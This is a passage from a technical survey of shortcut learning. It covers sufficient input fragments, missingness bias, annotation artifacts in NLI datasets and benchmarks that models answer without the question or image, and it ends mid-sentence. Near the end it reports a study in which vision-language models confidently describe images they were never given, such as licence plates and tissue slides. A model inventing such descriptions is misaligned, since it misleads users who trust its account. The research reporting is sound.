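Some ways of removing tokens disturb a model more than others. Hase and colleagues trained BERT and RoBERTa models on SNLI and on SST-2, a dataset of short film-review texts, with ten random seeds each. They then removed a random 20, 50 or 80% of the tokens in five ways, using the same tokens each time so that only the method differed. Hiding tokens from the attention mechanism and replacing them with MASK preserved accuracy best. Setting their vectors to zero lowered accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than MASK did. Deletion, which Feng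 and colleagues used for input reduction, lowered it by up to 4.72 points more than hiding did. The fifth method, averaging the model's predictions over plausible replacement words, was often more than 10 points worse than the best method, perhaps because the replacement words added new evidence.

Their main remedy is to include reduced inputs in training. In Counterfactual Training, each batch includes a second copy of every example with the same label but only 5, 10, 20 or 50% of its tokens, chosen at random. This made BERT up to 22.9 points more accurate on reduced SNLI inputs and almost eliminated the differences between the removal methods tested. Accuracy on complete inputs fell by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets.

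Counterfactual Training also changed how sufficient the fragments were. For SNLI, Hase and colleagues searched random fragments for those that best preserved the model's original prediction. Ordinary models were 1.54 points more confident on these fragments than on the full inputs, while models trained with Counterfactual Training were 15.38 points less confident. Much of the apparent sufficiency on SNLI therefore seems to have arisen because the ordinary models had not been trained on fragments.

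The effect was much smaller on four datasets with longer documents. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, models were more confident on the selected fragments by 0.58 points before the training and by 2.51 after it. Hase and colleagues always kept the question on these datasets and shortened only the document, which probably contained a lot of redundant text. So unfamiliar inputs explain some cases of sufficiency but not all.

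### Missing pixels

A convolutional network needs a value for every pixel, so experimenters can't remove part of an image the way they can delete a word from a text. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out square patches in ImageNet photographs and tested ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, on the results. For a photograph of a flatworm, the prediction changed to "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which patches they covered. When they covered a random half of each image, the predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, including mazes, crossword puzzles and cartons. The network was apparently responding to the pattern of black squares, an effect Jain and colleagues call missingness bias.

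In these examples, the bias makes unimportant patches look important, because covering them changes the answer. But it can also make a fragment look sufficient. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, describe a brain-scan classifier that tends to switch from "tumour" to "healthy" when they black out irrelevant regions, even if the tumour is still visible. If the original prediction was already "healthy", the same tendency would help preserve it, and almost any fragment might look sufficient.

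The objection also applies to the pixel subsets found by Carter and colleagues, who replaced about 95% of each CIFAR-10 image with the mean colour. Jain and colleagues tried both mean colour and black on ImageNet and found much the same bias. Carter's team also trained new networks on the fragments, which made such images familiar to those networks, but the choice of pixels may itself have encoded the class.

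A vision transformer offers a better way to remove part of an image than filling it with an artificial colour. The model divides the image into patches and turns each one into a token that includes its position. Its attention layers can process any number of tokens, so experimenters can drop the tokens for the unwanted patches and run the network on the rest, which keep their original positions.

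When Jain and colleagues removed large parts of an image with this method, a small vision transformer usually kept its prediction. When the prediction changed, the new class was usually related to the old one. The transformer also did much better than ResNet-50 when they blacked out pixels instead, so some of the improvement came from the network itself. Retraining with half the patches missing made ResNet-50 considerably more stable but hardly changed the transformer, presumably because dropped tokens already had little effect on its predictions.

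Newer architectures haven't removed the problem altogether. The brain-scan classifier was a vision transformer, though it received black patches rather than a shorter list of tokens. Sridhar and colleagues also found missingness bias in Llama-3.1-8B, a language model, and in XGBoost, a decision-tree system. XGBoost can handle missing values directly, but using this feature made the bias worse on two medical datasets.

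Sridhar and colleagues reduced the bias by adding one linear layer after the model's outputs. The layer turns the list of class scores z into Wz + b, with W and b chosen so that the prediction for a masked input matches the one for the complete input as often as possible. This often worked at least as well as retraining the whole model. They conclude that missingness bias is often a superficial distortion of the outputs. Their measure of bias only partly supports this, because it compares how often the model predicts each class before and after masking, and these frequencies can match even when individual predictions are wrong.

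### Three forms of sufficiency

Whether a fragment is sufficient depends on what replaces the rest of the input. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, distinguish three definitions. Let S be the part that the experimenter keeps, z an input that supplies values for everything else, and f the predicted label:

baseline sufficiency: f(x_S; z) = f(x) for one fixed z

probabilistic sufficiency: Pr[f(x_S; z) = f(x)] ≥ 1 − δ for z drawn at random

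robust sufficiency: f(x_S; z) = f(x) for every z within distance ε of x

Blacking out pixels or replacing words with MASK tests baseline sufficiency. For probabilistic sufficiency, the experimenter chooses a distribution for z and an acceptable failure rate δ. Robust sufficiency allows no failures within the chosen distance of the original input.

A fragment can easily pass one test and fail another. Bassan and colleagues applied all three tests to fragments from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and two of the tests to fragments from SNLI and from IMDB, a set of film reviews. They found the fragments with two existing search methods, SIS and Anchors. SIS is the backward selection method that produced Carter's pixel subsets. Anchors looks for features that keep the prediction the same in most randomly altered copies of an input. The table shows the percentage of fragments that passed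 each test.

| Dataset and search method | Baseline | Probabilistic | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, SIS | 46.1 | 90.72 | 98.08 |
| MNIST, Anchors | 16.06 | 91.06 | 97.51 |
| IMDB, SIS | 97.89 | 88.97 | not tested |
| IMDB, Anchors | 39.6 | 89.1 | not tested |
| SNLI, SIS | 49.29 | 44.84 | not tested |
| SNLI, Anchors | 40.24 | 35.24 | not tested |

The high scores for robust sufficiency on MNIST show robustness only to small changes in the pixels outside the fragment. Each of these pixels could change by at most 0.12, on a scale that normally runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white), so the rest of the digit stayed visible. The baseline test made those pixels black, and most of the fragments failed that test. Robust sufficiency is the strictest of the three tests only if the allowed changes are large enough to include those in the other two.

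Bassan and colleagues also trained networks to output a sufficient fragment along with each prediction. For IMDB, the fragments averaged 29% of the review when MASK replaced the other words, and 50% when random words did. Bassan and colleagues suggest that random words make the prediction harder to preserve because they can introduce evidence for the opposite label. The 50% may also partly reflect the method, which tends to select half the input when the pressure to keep fragments short is weak. On MNIST, the fragments were much smaller when the other pixels were replaced with random ones (0.65% of the image) than with black ones (23.69%).

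Deleting words without replacing them can be an even weaker test. Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations*, show that a fragment may pass this test and still provide no information about the classifier. Their example program checks whether a graph is free of loops. Removing parts of a loop-free graph can never create a loop, so even a single point keeps the label. A text classifier that looks for insults would behave similarly, because every fragment of a polite comment is also free of insults. Fragments are therefore weak evidence whenever the label means that something is absent.

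They also point out that a fragment can fail to guarantee a label even when the inputs are familiar. "Great" is positive but "not great" is negative, so "great" cannot guarantee a positive label in every context. In SST-2, 21% of the examples appear word for word inside another example with the opposite label. That share is unusually high because the dataset includes phrases cut from longer sentences, but one such pair is enough to rule out a guarantee for every example.

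Only robust sufficiency over a wide range of realistic texts would support the claim that the rest of the input did not matter, meaning that no other wording there would have changed the answer. Baseline sufficiency covers only one replacement. Probabilistic sufficiency covers typical replacements if the distribution is realistic, but random words mostly produce nonsense. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers often criticize the non-probabilistic definition as too strict. For language, though, the strictness is useful. A competent reader would almost never pass such a test on one word, since "superb" can appear in "far from superb". A model that did pass would have a crude rule, like the classifier at the start of this section, which labels every text containing "superb" as positive. Even then, the test could not show whether the classifier had also used "excellent".

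### What fragments can still establish

These objections don't undermine the finding that models are often confident about fragments people can't interpret. Redundancy and hindsight bias affect conclusions about how a model processed the full input, but this finding is about its response to the fragment. Unfamiliarity with fragments may explain the confidence, but doesn't justify it. A model shouldn't have a confidence of 0.91 when the question has been reduced to "did", because that question is unanswerable.

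A sufficient fragment doesn't show that the model ignored the other words when they were present. Deleting "Broncos" barely changed DrQA's confidence, but the model may still have used the name in the full question. The internal evidence from BERT suggests that question words can matter even when a search finds them dispensable, although BERT may not work the same way as DrQA.

A better test of whether a model uses a word is to replace it with another that changes the correct answer. Replacing "Broncos" with "Panthers" gives "Where did the Panthers practice for the Super Bowl?" This is an ordinary question, so its form should not confuse the model, and only the name identifies the team. If DrQA still answered "Stanford University", it would have failed to use the name when the answer depended on it. If it switched to San Jose State's facility, it would have shown that it can use the name,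 even though deleting "Broncos" made almost no difference.

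## What in the training data lets a fragment predict the label?

Some fragments predict the label because of how people produced the data. The best-studied case is SNLI, whose premises are captions of Flickr photographs. Crowd workers read a caption and wrote three hypotheses for it: one that was definitely true (entailment), one that might be true (neutral) and one that was definitely not true (contradiction). Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) argue in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* that workers found quick ways of writing hypotheses, and that these habits left recognisable words in the text.

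The instructions may have suggested some of these habits. For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", they gave "There are animals outdoors" as an entailment, "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" as neutral and "The pets are sitting on a couch" as a contradiction. Many workers seem to have followed the patterns in these examples.

| Label | What workers often did | Words that came to mark the label |
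|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Replaced a specific word with a general one, or an exact number with a vague one | animal, instrument, outdoors, least |
| Neutral | Added a detail, cause or purpose that the caption didn't mention | tall, sad, favorite, because |
| Contradiction | Denied the caption, or described people as doing nothing | nobody, no, sleeping, cat |

"Sleeping" contradicts almost any activity, and "cat" probably became a marker of contradiction because so many of the photographs showed dogs. The length of the hypothesis also helped predict the label. The median neutral hypothesis had nine tokens, while 60% of entailed ones had seven or fewer.

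### Classifiers that never see the premise

To measure how much these traces reveal, Gururangan and colleagues trained fastText, a simple classifier that uses single words and pairs of neighbouring words, to predict the label from the hypothesis alone. It labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. They also tested this on MultiNLI, a later dataset for which workers wrote hypotheses in the same way, but from premises in many genres. There the classifier scored 53.9% and 52.3% on the two test sets, compared with about 35% for always choosing the most common label.

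Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran a similar test with a recurrent network on ten datasets. On six of them, the network was more accurate than always guessing the most common label.

| Dataset | Origin of the hypotheses | Most common label | Hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Crowd workers wrote them | 34.28 | 69.00 |
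| SPR | Templates filled from an older dataset | 65.44 | 86.57 |
| FN+ | A program replaced words with paraphrases | 57.48 | 61.11 |
| SICK | Rules altered existing sentences | 56.87 | 56.87 |

The reasons differ between datasets. SPR includes hypotheses such as "Experts were sentient", which a classifier can label using world knowledge (experts are people) without making the intended inference. In FN+, bad paraphrases often produced ungrammatical sentences, and these usually had the label "not entailed". Poliak and colleagues checked 50 sentences that their classifier had correctly labelled "entailed" and 50 that it had correctly labelled "not entailed". In the first group, 88% were grammatical, compared with only 20% in the second.

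A hypothesis-only classifier shows how well the label can be predicted without the premise. To find out whether models that also see the premise rely on the same clues, Gururangan and colleagues divided the test set into "easy" examples, which fastText got right from the hypothesis alone, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. The best of the three models they tested, DIIN, scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. They conclude that such models rely heavily on artefacts. But a model that used only the same clues as fastText would have scored close to zero on the hard examples, so DIIN must have used other evidence, most likely the premise. The hard examples may also be harder for reasons unrelated to artefacts.

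Deleting the easy examples doesn't necessarily solve the problem. If someone removes every contradiction that contains "no", the word remains in neutral and entailed hypotheses and becomes a clue to those labels. Researchers still use hypothesis-only baselines. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), for example, builds one from ELECTRA, a pretrained language model. These baselines are the same kind of test as withholding the question or the image from current models.

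### Ratings in film reviews

Film reviews can include a score, which is a more direct clue to the label. Filippova and Ebert (2022), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, report that "7 out of 10" can be enough for a model to predict a positive label even after someone has rewritten the rest of the review to be negative. They mention this as background and give no figures.

A fragment can likely predict the label because of how researchers label reviews. *Thumbs up?*, an early paper on sentiment classification from 2002, automatically converted reviewers' star or number ratings into labels. If a rating stays in the text, a classifier can learn to predict the label from that rating alone. *Seeing stars*, from 2005, avoided this by removing explicit ratings from the reviews.

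Filippova and Ebert also planted an artefact by adding two invented words, "zeroa" and "onea", to some SST-2 reviews and setting each review's label by which word came first. Other reviews contained only one of the words and kept their original label, so the model had to learn the combination. A BERT model trained on this mixture scored 100% on test reviews with the planted pair, while a similar model trained on the original data performed at chance. Because the researchers controlled the artefact, this is good evidence that a regularity in the data can create a shortcut in the model.

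### Overlapping words

A hypothesis-only classifier can't detect an artefact in how the hypothesis relates to the premise. One quick way to write an entailed hypothesis is to delete words from the premise. Gururangan and colleagues found that 8.8% of the entailed hypotheses in SNLI used only words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. A model could therefore learn to answer "entailment" whenever the premise contains all the words of the hypothesis.

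In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) counted the MultiNLI training examples that supported or contradicted this rule and each of two narrower versions of it.

| Rule: answer "entailment" if the hypothesis is | Pair on which the rule fails | Supporting | Contradicting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made up of words from the premise | The doctor was paid by the actor. / The doctor paid the actor. | 2,158 | 261 |
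| An unbroken stretch of the premise | The doctor near the actor danced. / The actor danced. | 1,274 | 72 |
| A complete grammatical unit of the premise | If the artist slept, the actor ran. / The artist slept. | 1,004 | 58 |

The broadest rule gives the right answer for 89% of the pairs it applies to. The 261 exceptions are weak evidence against it, because 133 of them have a negation in the premise that is missing from the hypothesis, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can handle those 133 with a second crude rule about negation and keep the first.

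McCoy and colleagues then built HANS, a test set of 30,000 sentence pairs generated from templates. The rules give the right answer for only half of the pairs. The researchers tested four models trained on MultiNLI, including BERT, which scored 84.1% on MultiNLI's own test set. All four were almost always right when the answer was "entailment", but they mostly scored below 10% on the pairs where the rules fail. Guessing would give 50%. BERT got 0% on pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

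Crowd workers also found the sentences somewhat hard, averaging 76% accuracy. But they scored nearly the same on both halves (75% and 77%), so they were evidently not following the overlap rules.

McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the MultiNLI training set, an increase of about 8%, and retrained all four models. The models then did very well on HANS, except that the one with no access to word order failed where order was essential. BERT's accuracy on MultiNLI rose slightly, to 84.4%. This suggests that the original data had too few examples that required word order for BERT to learn to use it in this task.

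The added pairs used the same templates as the test, so the result doesn't show that BERT had learned to reason about sentence structure in general. When the researchers left some templates out of the added data, BERT transferred what it had learned to some of them but not others. It scored 0% on passive sentences that did entail the hypothesis, probably because the added data still contained many passives that did not, and so introduced a new artefact.

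### How biased writing makes a word predictive

"Sleeping", "nobody" and "7 out of 10" are all small parts of the input that predict a label by themselves. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, propose that no part this small should do so in a test of language understanding. They define a competency problem as one in which every label is equally likely given any single feature, such as the presence of a word. With y for the label and xᵢ for a feature, and two possible labels, this means

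p(y | xᵢ) = 0.5 for every i

By this definition, even the link between "amazing" and positive reviews is spurious, since the word can follow a negation or be sarcastic.

Gardner and colleagues model biased writing as selective rejection. Suppose that "amazing" is equally common in positive and negative reviews in an unbiased pool, from which a writer draws one review at a time. If the writer draws a negative review with "amazing" in it, they discard it with probability r and draw again. For every 100 positive reviews with the word, only 100(1 − r) negative ones survive. The probability that a review containing "amazing" is positive is then

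p(positive | amazing) = 1 / (2 − r)

The expected share is 1/(2 − r), which is 0.5 when r = 0, 0.67 when r = 0.5, and 0.91 when r = 0.9. Gardner and colleagues use the model to represent anything that makes certain combinations of word and label less common, including habits, social biases and the examples in the instructions, and don't claim that people literally follow it when they write. Collecting more data from the same process doesn't help, because the expected share stays the same and only the random variation around it shrinks.

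A small skew may also arise by chance, so they use a significance test. If a word occurs n times and a share p̂ of those occurrences has a given label, the test statistic is

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

where p₀ is the share expected without bias, which is 1/3 for SNLI's three labels.

In the word counts published by Poliak and colleagues, for example, "sleeping" occurs 108 times in SNLI hypotheses, and 88% of those hypotheses are contradictions. The standard error is √(0.2222/108) = 0.045, so z = (0.88 − 0.333)/0.045, or about 12. Gardner and colleagues tested 28,000 words at a significance level of 0.01, which they divided by 28,000 to guard against false alarms from so many tests. The resulting threshold for z is about 4.96, well below the value for "sleeping".

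| Word | Occurrences | Share with its most common label | z | Above 4.96? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sleeping | 108 | 0.88 (contradiction) | 12.0 | yes |
| speaking | 7 | 0.86 (entailment) | 2.9 | no |
| a common word (invented) | 10,000 | 0.36 | 5.7 | yes |

"Speaking" has nearly the same skew as "sleeping" but is too rare for that skew to be statistically significant. The invented common word is frequent enough that a skew of less than three percentage points is significant. In the full SNLI data, the two words with the strongest statistical evidence for "neutral" were "for" and "to", presumably because workers often added a purpose such as "to catch a stick".

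Models pick up these slight skews. Gardner and colleagues took an ALBERT model trained on SNLI and gave it single words as inputs. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z values and the 50 with the lowest. On average, the model gave the label a higher probability for the high-z words, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 7.9 for neutral and 12.5 for contradiction. One-word inputs are out-of-distribution, as the researchers acknowledge, so the model may treat the same words differently in a sentence. But both groups were equally unnatural in form, so the difference between them is more informative than either average.

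Their account also explains why some ways of repairing a dataset work better than others. Suppose that 80% of the reviews containing "amazing" are positive, and editors change the reviews but leave that word in place. If every edit reverses the label, only 20% of the edited reviews will be positive, so "amazing" will predict a negative label as well as it used to predict a positive one. If half of the edits reverse the label, 50% will be positive, and the word will no longer predict the label. In line with this, edits to BoolQ questions removed most of the skews, and they changed the label a little under half the time for a typical word. Edits to IMDB reviews always changed the label, and the edited reviews had about as many skewed words as the originals.

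### Is every such correlation spurious?

Eisenstein (2022) objects in *Informativeness and Invariance* that this definition treats very different correlations alike. His example is "the pizza was amazing", in a collection where both "pizza" and "amazing" correlate with positive reviews. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" would usually leave the sentiment unchanged, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" would reverse it. It is also easy to imagine reviewers who dislike pizza, but hard to imagine any who use "amazing" as an insult.

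He makes the point precisely with a small grammar that generates reviews of pizza and sushi. A number α between −1 and 1 sets how strongly the food goes with the sentiment, so that

p(positive | pizza) = (1 + α)/2

With α = 0.6, 80% of pizza reviews are positive. In another city α might be −0.6, and a classifier that had learned to treat "pizza" as a sign of a positive review would misclassify 80% of the pizza reviews there. Changing the food in a review would never change its label, so the label is counterfactually invariant to the food. Eisenstein argues that efforts to remove artefacts should concentrate on features like this, which predict the label even though changing them would not change it.

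Making every word uninformative would also require a very strange dataset. In his grammar, α would have to be zero, and half of the positive reviews ("wasn't disappointing") and half of the negative ones ("wasn't great") would have to use a negation. Even then, changing the adjective or adding a negation would reverse the label, so a word can be essential to a sentence's meaning even if it doesn't help predict the label by itself.

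Eisenstein concludes that statistics alone can't identify the harmful correlations, so people have to use what they know about the task. The pneumonia scans with the metal token are an easy case, since moving the token would not change the patient's diagnosis. The word "sleeping" is harder to classify. Changing it to "running" may well change the correct label, so a model should use the word, but it has to compare the word with the premise. For example, the premise "A man naps on a bench" entails the hypothesis "A man is sleeping". *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) argues that features like this, on which the label partly depends, are the more common kind in language tasks. Neither Gardner's criterion nor counterfactual invariance fits them.

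### Training on 5% of the pixels

Researchers can't count crowd workers' phrases in images, so Carter and colleagues tested for predictive fragments by training new networks on only the selected 5% of pixels in each CIFAR-10 image. If the original network had merely been overconfident about meaningless fragments, the new networks should have learned little that generalized to new images.

| ResNet18 trained and tested on | Accuracy (%) |
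|---|---|
| Full images | 95.17 |
| The selected 5% of pixels | 94.96 |
| A random 5% of pixels | 51.27 |

On ImageNet, an Inception v3 network trained and tested on a selected 10% of each image's pixels classified 71.4% of images correctly, compared with about 77.5% for the standard version on whole images. Carter and colleagues infer that the selected pixels carry real statistical signals that hold in both the training and test images.

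Another possibility is that the new network can infer which class the old one predicted from the positions of the selected pixels rather than their colours. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) analyses this kind of leakage. If the task is to decide whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture, and a program blacks out the object, a new network can still get every answer right by detecting which side is black.

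Their argument uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let C be the class, M the mask (the pattern of kept and removed positions) and X′ the masked image. Then

I(X′; C) = I(C; X′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | X′)

The left side is all the information about the class in the masked image, which limits how well any new network can do. I(C; X′ | M) is the information the masked image adds once the mask is known, which is what the experimenter wants to measure. I(C; M) is the information in the mask alone, and I(C; M | X′) is what the mask adds once the masked image is known. If the removed pixels all have the same fixed colour, the mask is visible in the image, so this last term is close to zero and the left side includes all the information in the mask.

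Masks alone can carry a lot of information about the label. Rong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on only the masks from several methods that score the importance of pixels, with no colours from the CIFAR-10 images. With the most revealing masks, it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for their network on full images.

Carter's comparison with random pixels can't rule this out. A random mask is independent of the class, so I(C; M) is zero and the new network can use only the colours. A selected mask may provide more informative colours, a shape that indicates the class, or both. In an extreme case, a search might keep pixels near the top of every cat picture and near the bottom of every dog picture. A new network could then tell cats from dogs by the pixels' positions alone, and it would easily beat one trained on random pixels.

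As a precaution, Carter and colleagues selected pixels to preserve the class that the network had predicted, not the true one, so the search didn't reveal the right answer for images that the network had misclassified. But the network was right about 95% of the time, so a mask that revealed its prediction would usually reveal the true class too. The search also used the whole image, even for the test set. A mask that keeps 51 of 1,024 pixels can take about 2²⁸⁸ forms, far more than it needs to encode one of ten classes.

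Their other results fit both explanations. A second ResNet18 trained on full images recognised only 25.8% of the fragments selected with the first, but new networks of different designs could learn from the same fragments. Carter and colleagues take the first result to mean that different networks rely on different patterns in the images. It could equally mean that a network must be trained on the masks before it can use their shapes.

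Rong and colleagues tested masks from other methods, so applying their findings to these pixel subsets is an inference. A direct test would train a network on Carter's masks alone, with every kept pixel white and every other pixel black. Accuracy near 10% would support the original interpretation, and accuracy near 95% would mean the colours might have contributed nothing.

The random-pixel result doesn't have this problem. A network that sees a random 5% of each image classifies 51.27% of images correctly, about five times the rate expected from guessing, and the random mask contains no information about the class. Hypothesis-only classifiers also avoid the problem, because the experimenter removes the premise from every example regardless of its content.

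## Does answering without the question or the image prove a shortcut?

Hypothesis-only classifiers need thousands of labelled examples to learn the habits of a dataset's writers, but a large language model can often choose the right answer without seeing the question after only a few examples. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) showed this in *Artifacts or Abduction* with a choices-only prompt. The prompt starts with 5 to 25 solved examples, then lists the four options of a new multiple-choice question in the same format, without the question, and asks for the letter of the correct option.

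"Artifacts or Abduction: How Do LLMs Answer Multiple-Choice Questions Without the Question?" tested four open models from 2023 using only the answer choices from three benchmarks: ARC (school science), MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) and HellaSwag (choosing the likeliest continuation of a short description). In 11 of the 12 combinations, the model did significantly better than always picking the letter that is most often correct. The best result was 58.5%, by LLaMA-2 70B on HellaSwag, 33 percentage points above that baseline. People wrote HellaSwag's correct endings and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so differences in style may have revealed the answers.

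The researchers examined three possible explanations, including memorization. To test for it, they showed the question but made the options useless, for example by printing the correct answer four times. Only a model that remembered the correct letter could do well, and the models barely beat the baseline even once. But a model that remembered the text of the answer would also fail this test, even though it could recognize that text among four different options.

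Next, they asked the models to judge each option alone as true or false. On ARC and MMLU, the models did worse this way than when they saw all four options together, so they were getting some information by comparing the options. Finally, they had LLaMA-2 invent a question to fit the options and then answer it. In 43 of 50 ARC items where this led to the right option, one of the options answered the invented question, and 42% of those questions had the same meaning as the original. In 50 cases where the model chose a wrong option, none of the invented questions had the same meaning as the original.

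### Reasoning models

Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, ran the choices-only test on 12 newer models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet. They took 1,000 questions each from ARC, MMLU and Super GPQA, a graduate-level benchmark. Each model answered once directly and once after writing out its reasoning.

All the models scored well above chance from the options alone, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC. Reasoning significantly improved accuracy in 25 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark when the question was present, but in only 15 when it was missing. On ARC and MMLU, the models did much better with the question than without it, so cues in the options can't account for all of their normal accuracy. On Super GPQA, three models did almost as well without the question as with it when they answered directly,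 but reasoning widened the gap for them too.

To find out how the models chose, the researchers read 180 of the reasoning traces for ARC. They found five strategies: recalling facts about the options, ruling out false options, noticing patterns among the options, guessing the missing question, and using a shallow cue, such as picking 1.5 because it looked like the "messiest" number. Shallow cues were associated with wrong answers. When a model guessed the missing question, its guess matched the original 83% of the time if it chose the right option and 9% of the time if it chose a wrong one.

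A written trace may not describe the computation that produced the answer. Balepur and colleagues ran several checks and found, for instance, that GPT-5 could predict a model's answer from its trace over 90% of the time. But a justification made up afterwards would also pass that check, and the researchers treat the traces only as soft evidence.

### The odd one out

One ARC item asks what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, one that gives off heat. The options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the car engine because it was the only option that didn't belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced "car engine" with "gas stove", which is also a correct answer, the model chose the glass bottle. Its original success therefore came from a shortcut unrelated to heat.

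Other items are harder to classify. Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) give an example in *BenchMarker*, a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice benchmarks. The options are Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can, and a model can reach the right answer in two ways.

| | Odd one out | Inferred question |
|---|---|---|
| What the model notices | Only one option is a drink | The other three don't break down naturally |
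| What it infers | The unusual option is probably correct | The question is probably about recycling |
| Answer | Soda can | Soda can |

The odd-one-out strategy would work equally well on a question about another topic, as long as the correct option stood out. The other strategy requires knowledge about waste and recycling, which the item presumably tests. Changing an option could distinguish the two strategies, as it did with the car engine. If "orange juice" replaced "medicine", the soda can would no longer be the only drink, but it would still be the only thing to recycle.

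BenchMarker distinguishes the strategies without changing the options. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet each choose an answer from the options alone and then guess the original question. Another language model judges whether the guess means the same as the real question. BenchMarker reports a shortcut if the models choose the right option, by majority vote, but the guessed question doesn't match. It would clear the soda can item if the guess were "Which of these can you recycle?" and flag it if the guess were "Which of these contains a drink?" In one of the 12 benchmarks that Balepur and colleagues audited, BenchMarker flagged 21% of the items.

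When people compared the guessed and original questions for 271 items, GPT-5's judgements agreed with theirs 82% of the time. Always answering "no shortcut" would have agreed 64% of the time. This confirms that GPT-5 is fairly good at recognizing matching questions, but not that a match rules out a shortcut, because the models choose an answer before they guess the question, and the answer is a strong clue. A model might pick the soda can because it is the only drink, then work out that a question with that answer is probably about recycling. BenchMarker would miss this shortcut. It could also wrongly flag an item that a model solved by using real knowledge to rule out false options, without guessing the question. The 83% and 9% figures have a similar problem, since a model that has found the right answer by any method can more easily guess the question.

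### Visual questions without the image

The same test works for vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. In *MMGist*, Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) collected 23,250 questions from 18 widely used visual benchmarks and gave only the text to five models, including GPT-5-Mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5. Each model answered every question eight times. Average accuracy was 66.7% on AI2D, which asks about science diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, a benchmark of college-level questions. Guessing among four options would give 25%.

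Yuan and colleagues then removed the questions that the models answered correctly too often, meaning more than 80% of the time for yes-or-no questions and more than 50% for others. This eliminated 9,465 questions, or 40.7% of the total. The researchers attribute the models' success partly to wording that makes only one answer plausible and partly to general knowledge. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) reports that many scores that hold up without the image come from models simply repeating one answer that is common in the test. On tasks that depended on the image, removing it lowered accuracy by up to 60 percentage points.

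These tests measure what a model can already answer. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, measure how much more a text-only model can answer after learning a benchmark's own patterns:

1. Divide the test questions at random into five parts.
2. Train a language model, Qwen2-7B, on the text and correct answers of four parts, without the images.
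3. Test it on the fifth part.
4. Repeat until each part has served as the test once, and compare the result with the model's score before this training.

The score is the average probability the model gives to the correct option. For questions with numerical answers, it measures how close the model's number is to the correct one.

| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Gain (from unrounded scores) |
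|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | 17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | 13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | 5.4 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | 4.1 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

The questions in VSI-Bench and CV-Bench come from templates, which leave strong patterns in the answers. More than half of the answers to VSI-Bench's counting questions are "2". Among CV-Bench's questions about which of two objects is closer, "books" is right in 60 of the 64 that include it, and "bookcase" is wrong in all 42 that include it.

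The training produced no gain on MMMU by this measure, yet GPT-4o correctly answered 52.3% of the benchmark's multiple-choice questions without the image. Brown and colleagues conclude that this success comes mainly from knowledge acquired in earlier training. That knowledge could include memorized MMMU questions as well as general facts, and this method can't be used to distinguish them because the model would have both before the experiment began.

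To reduce the bias in VSI-Bench, Brown's team wrote rules that removed 2,768 of its 5,130 questions, mostly ones whose answers were easy to predict from statistics. They tested LLaVA-Video-7B, a video model they had trained on 10,000 similar questions. After the removal, its score fell from 44.7 to 32.0 without the video and from 57.1 to 48.7 with it, so the gap between the two grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points. Removing the same number of questions at random left the gap at 12.4 on average, so the questions removed by the rules were ones for which the video mattered less.

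The gap widened this much for only one other model. The rules also changed what the benchmark tests, because they removed 85.7% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2.3% of the easy ones. The researchers therefore released the shorter version as a separate benchmark.

### Describing images that aren't there

Models sometimes describe the missing image in detail. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models from 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, 200 questions about images without supplying the images. On average, the models answered over 60% of the questions without mentioning the missing image or expressing any uncertainty. When asked for the number on a licence plate, Gemini 3 Pro gave one and added that the plate was from Texas. When asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and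 Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. Telling the models to base their statements on the visual evidence made this more common, and most then described non-existent images for 90 to 100% of the questions.

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, argue that ordinary training does little to prevent this. Let Q be the question, V the image and A the answer. The best possible model that ignores the image has a higher training loss than the best possible model that uses it, by exactly

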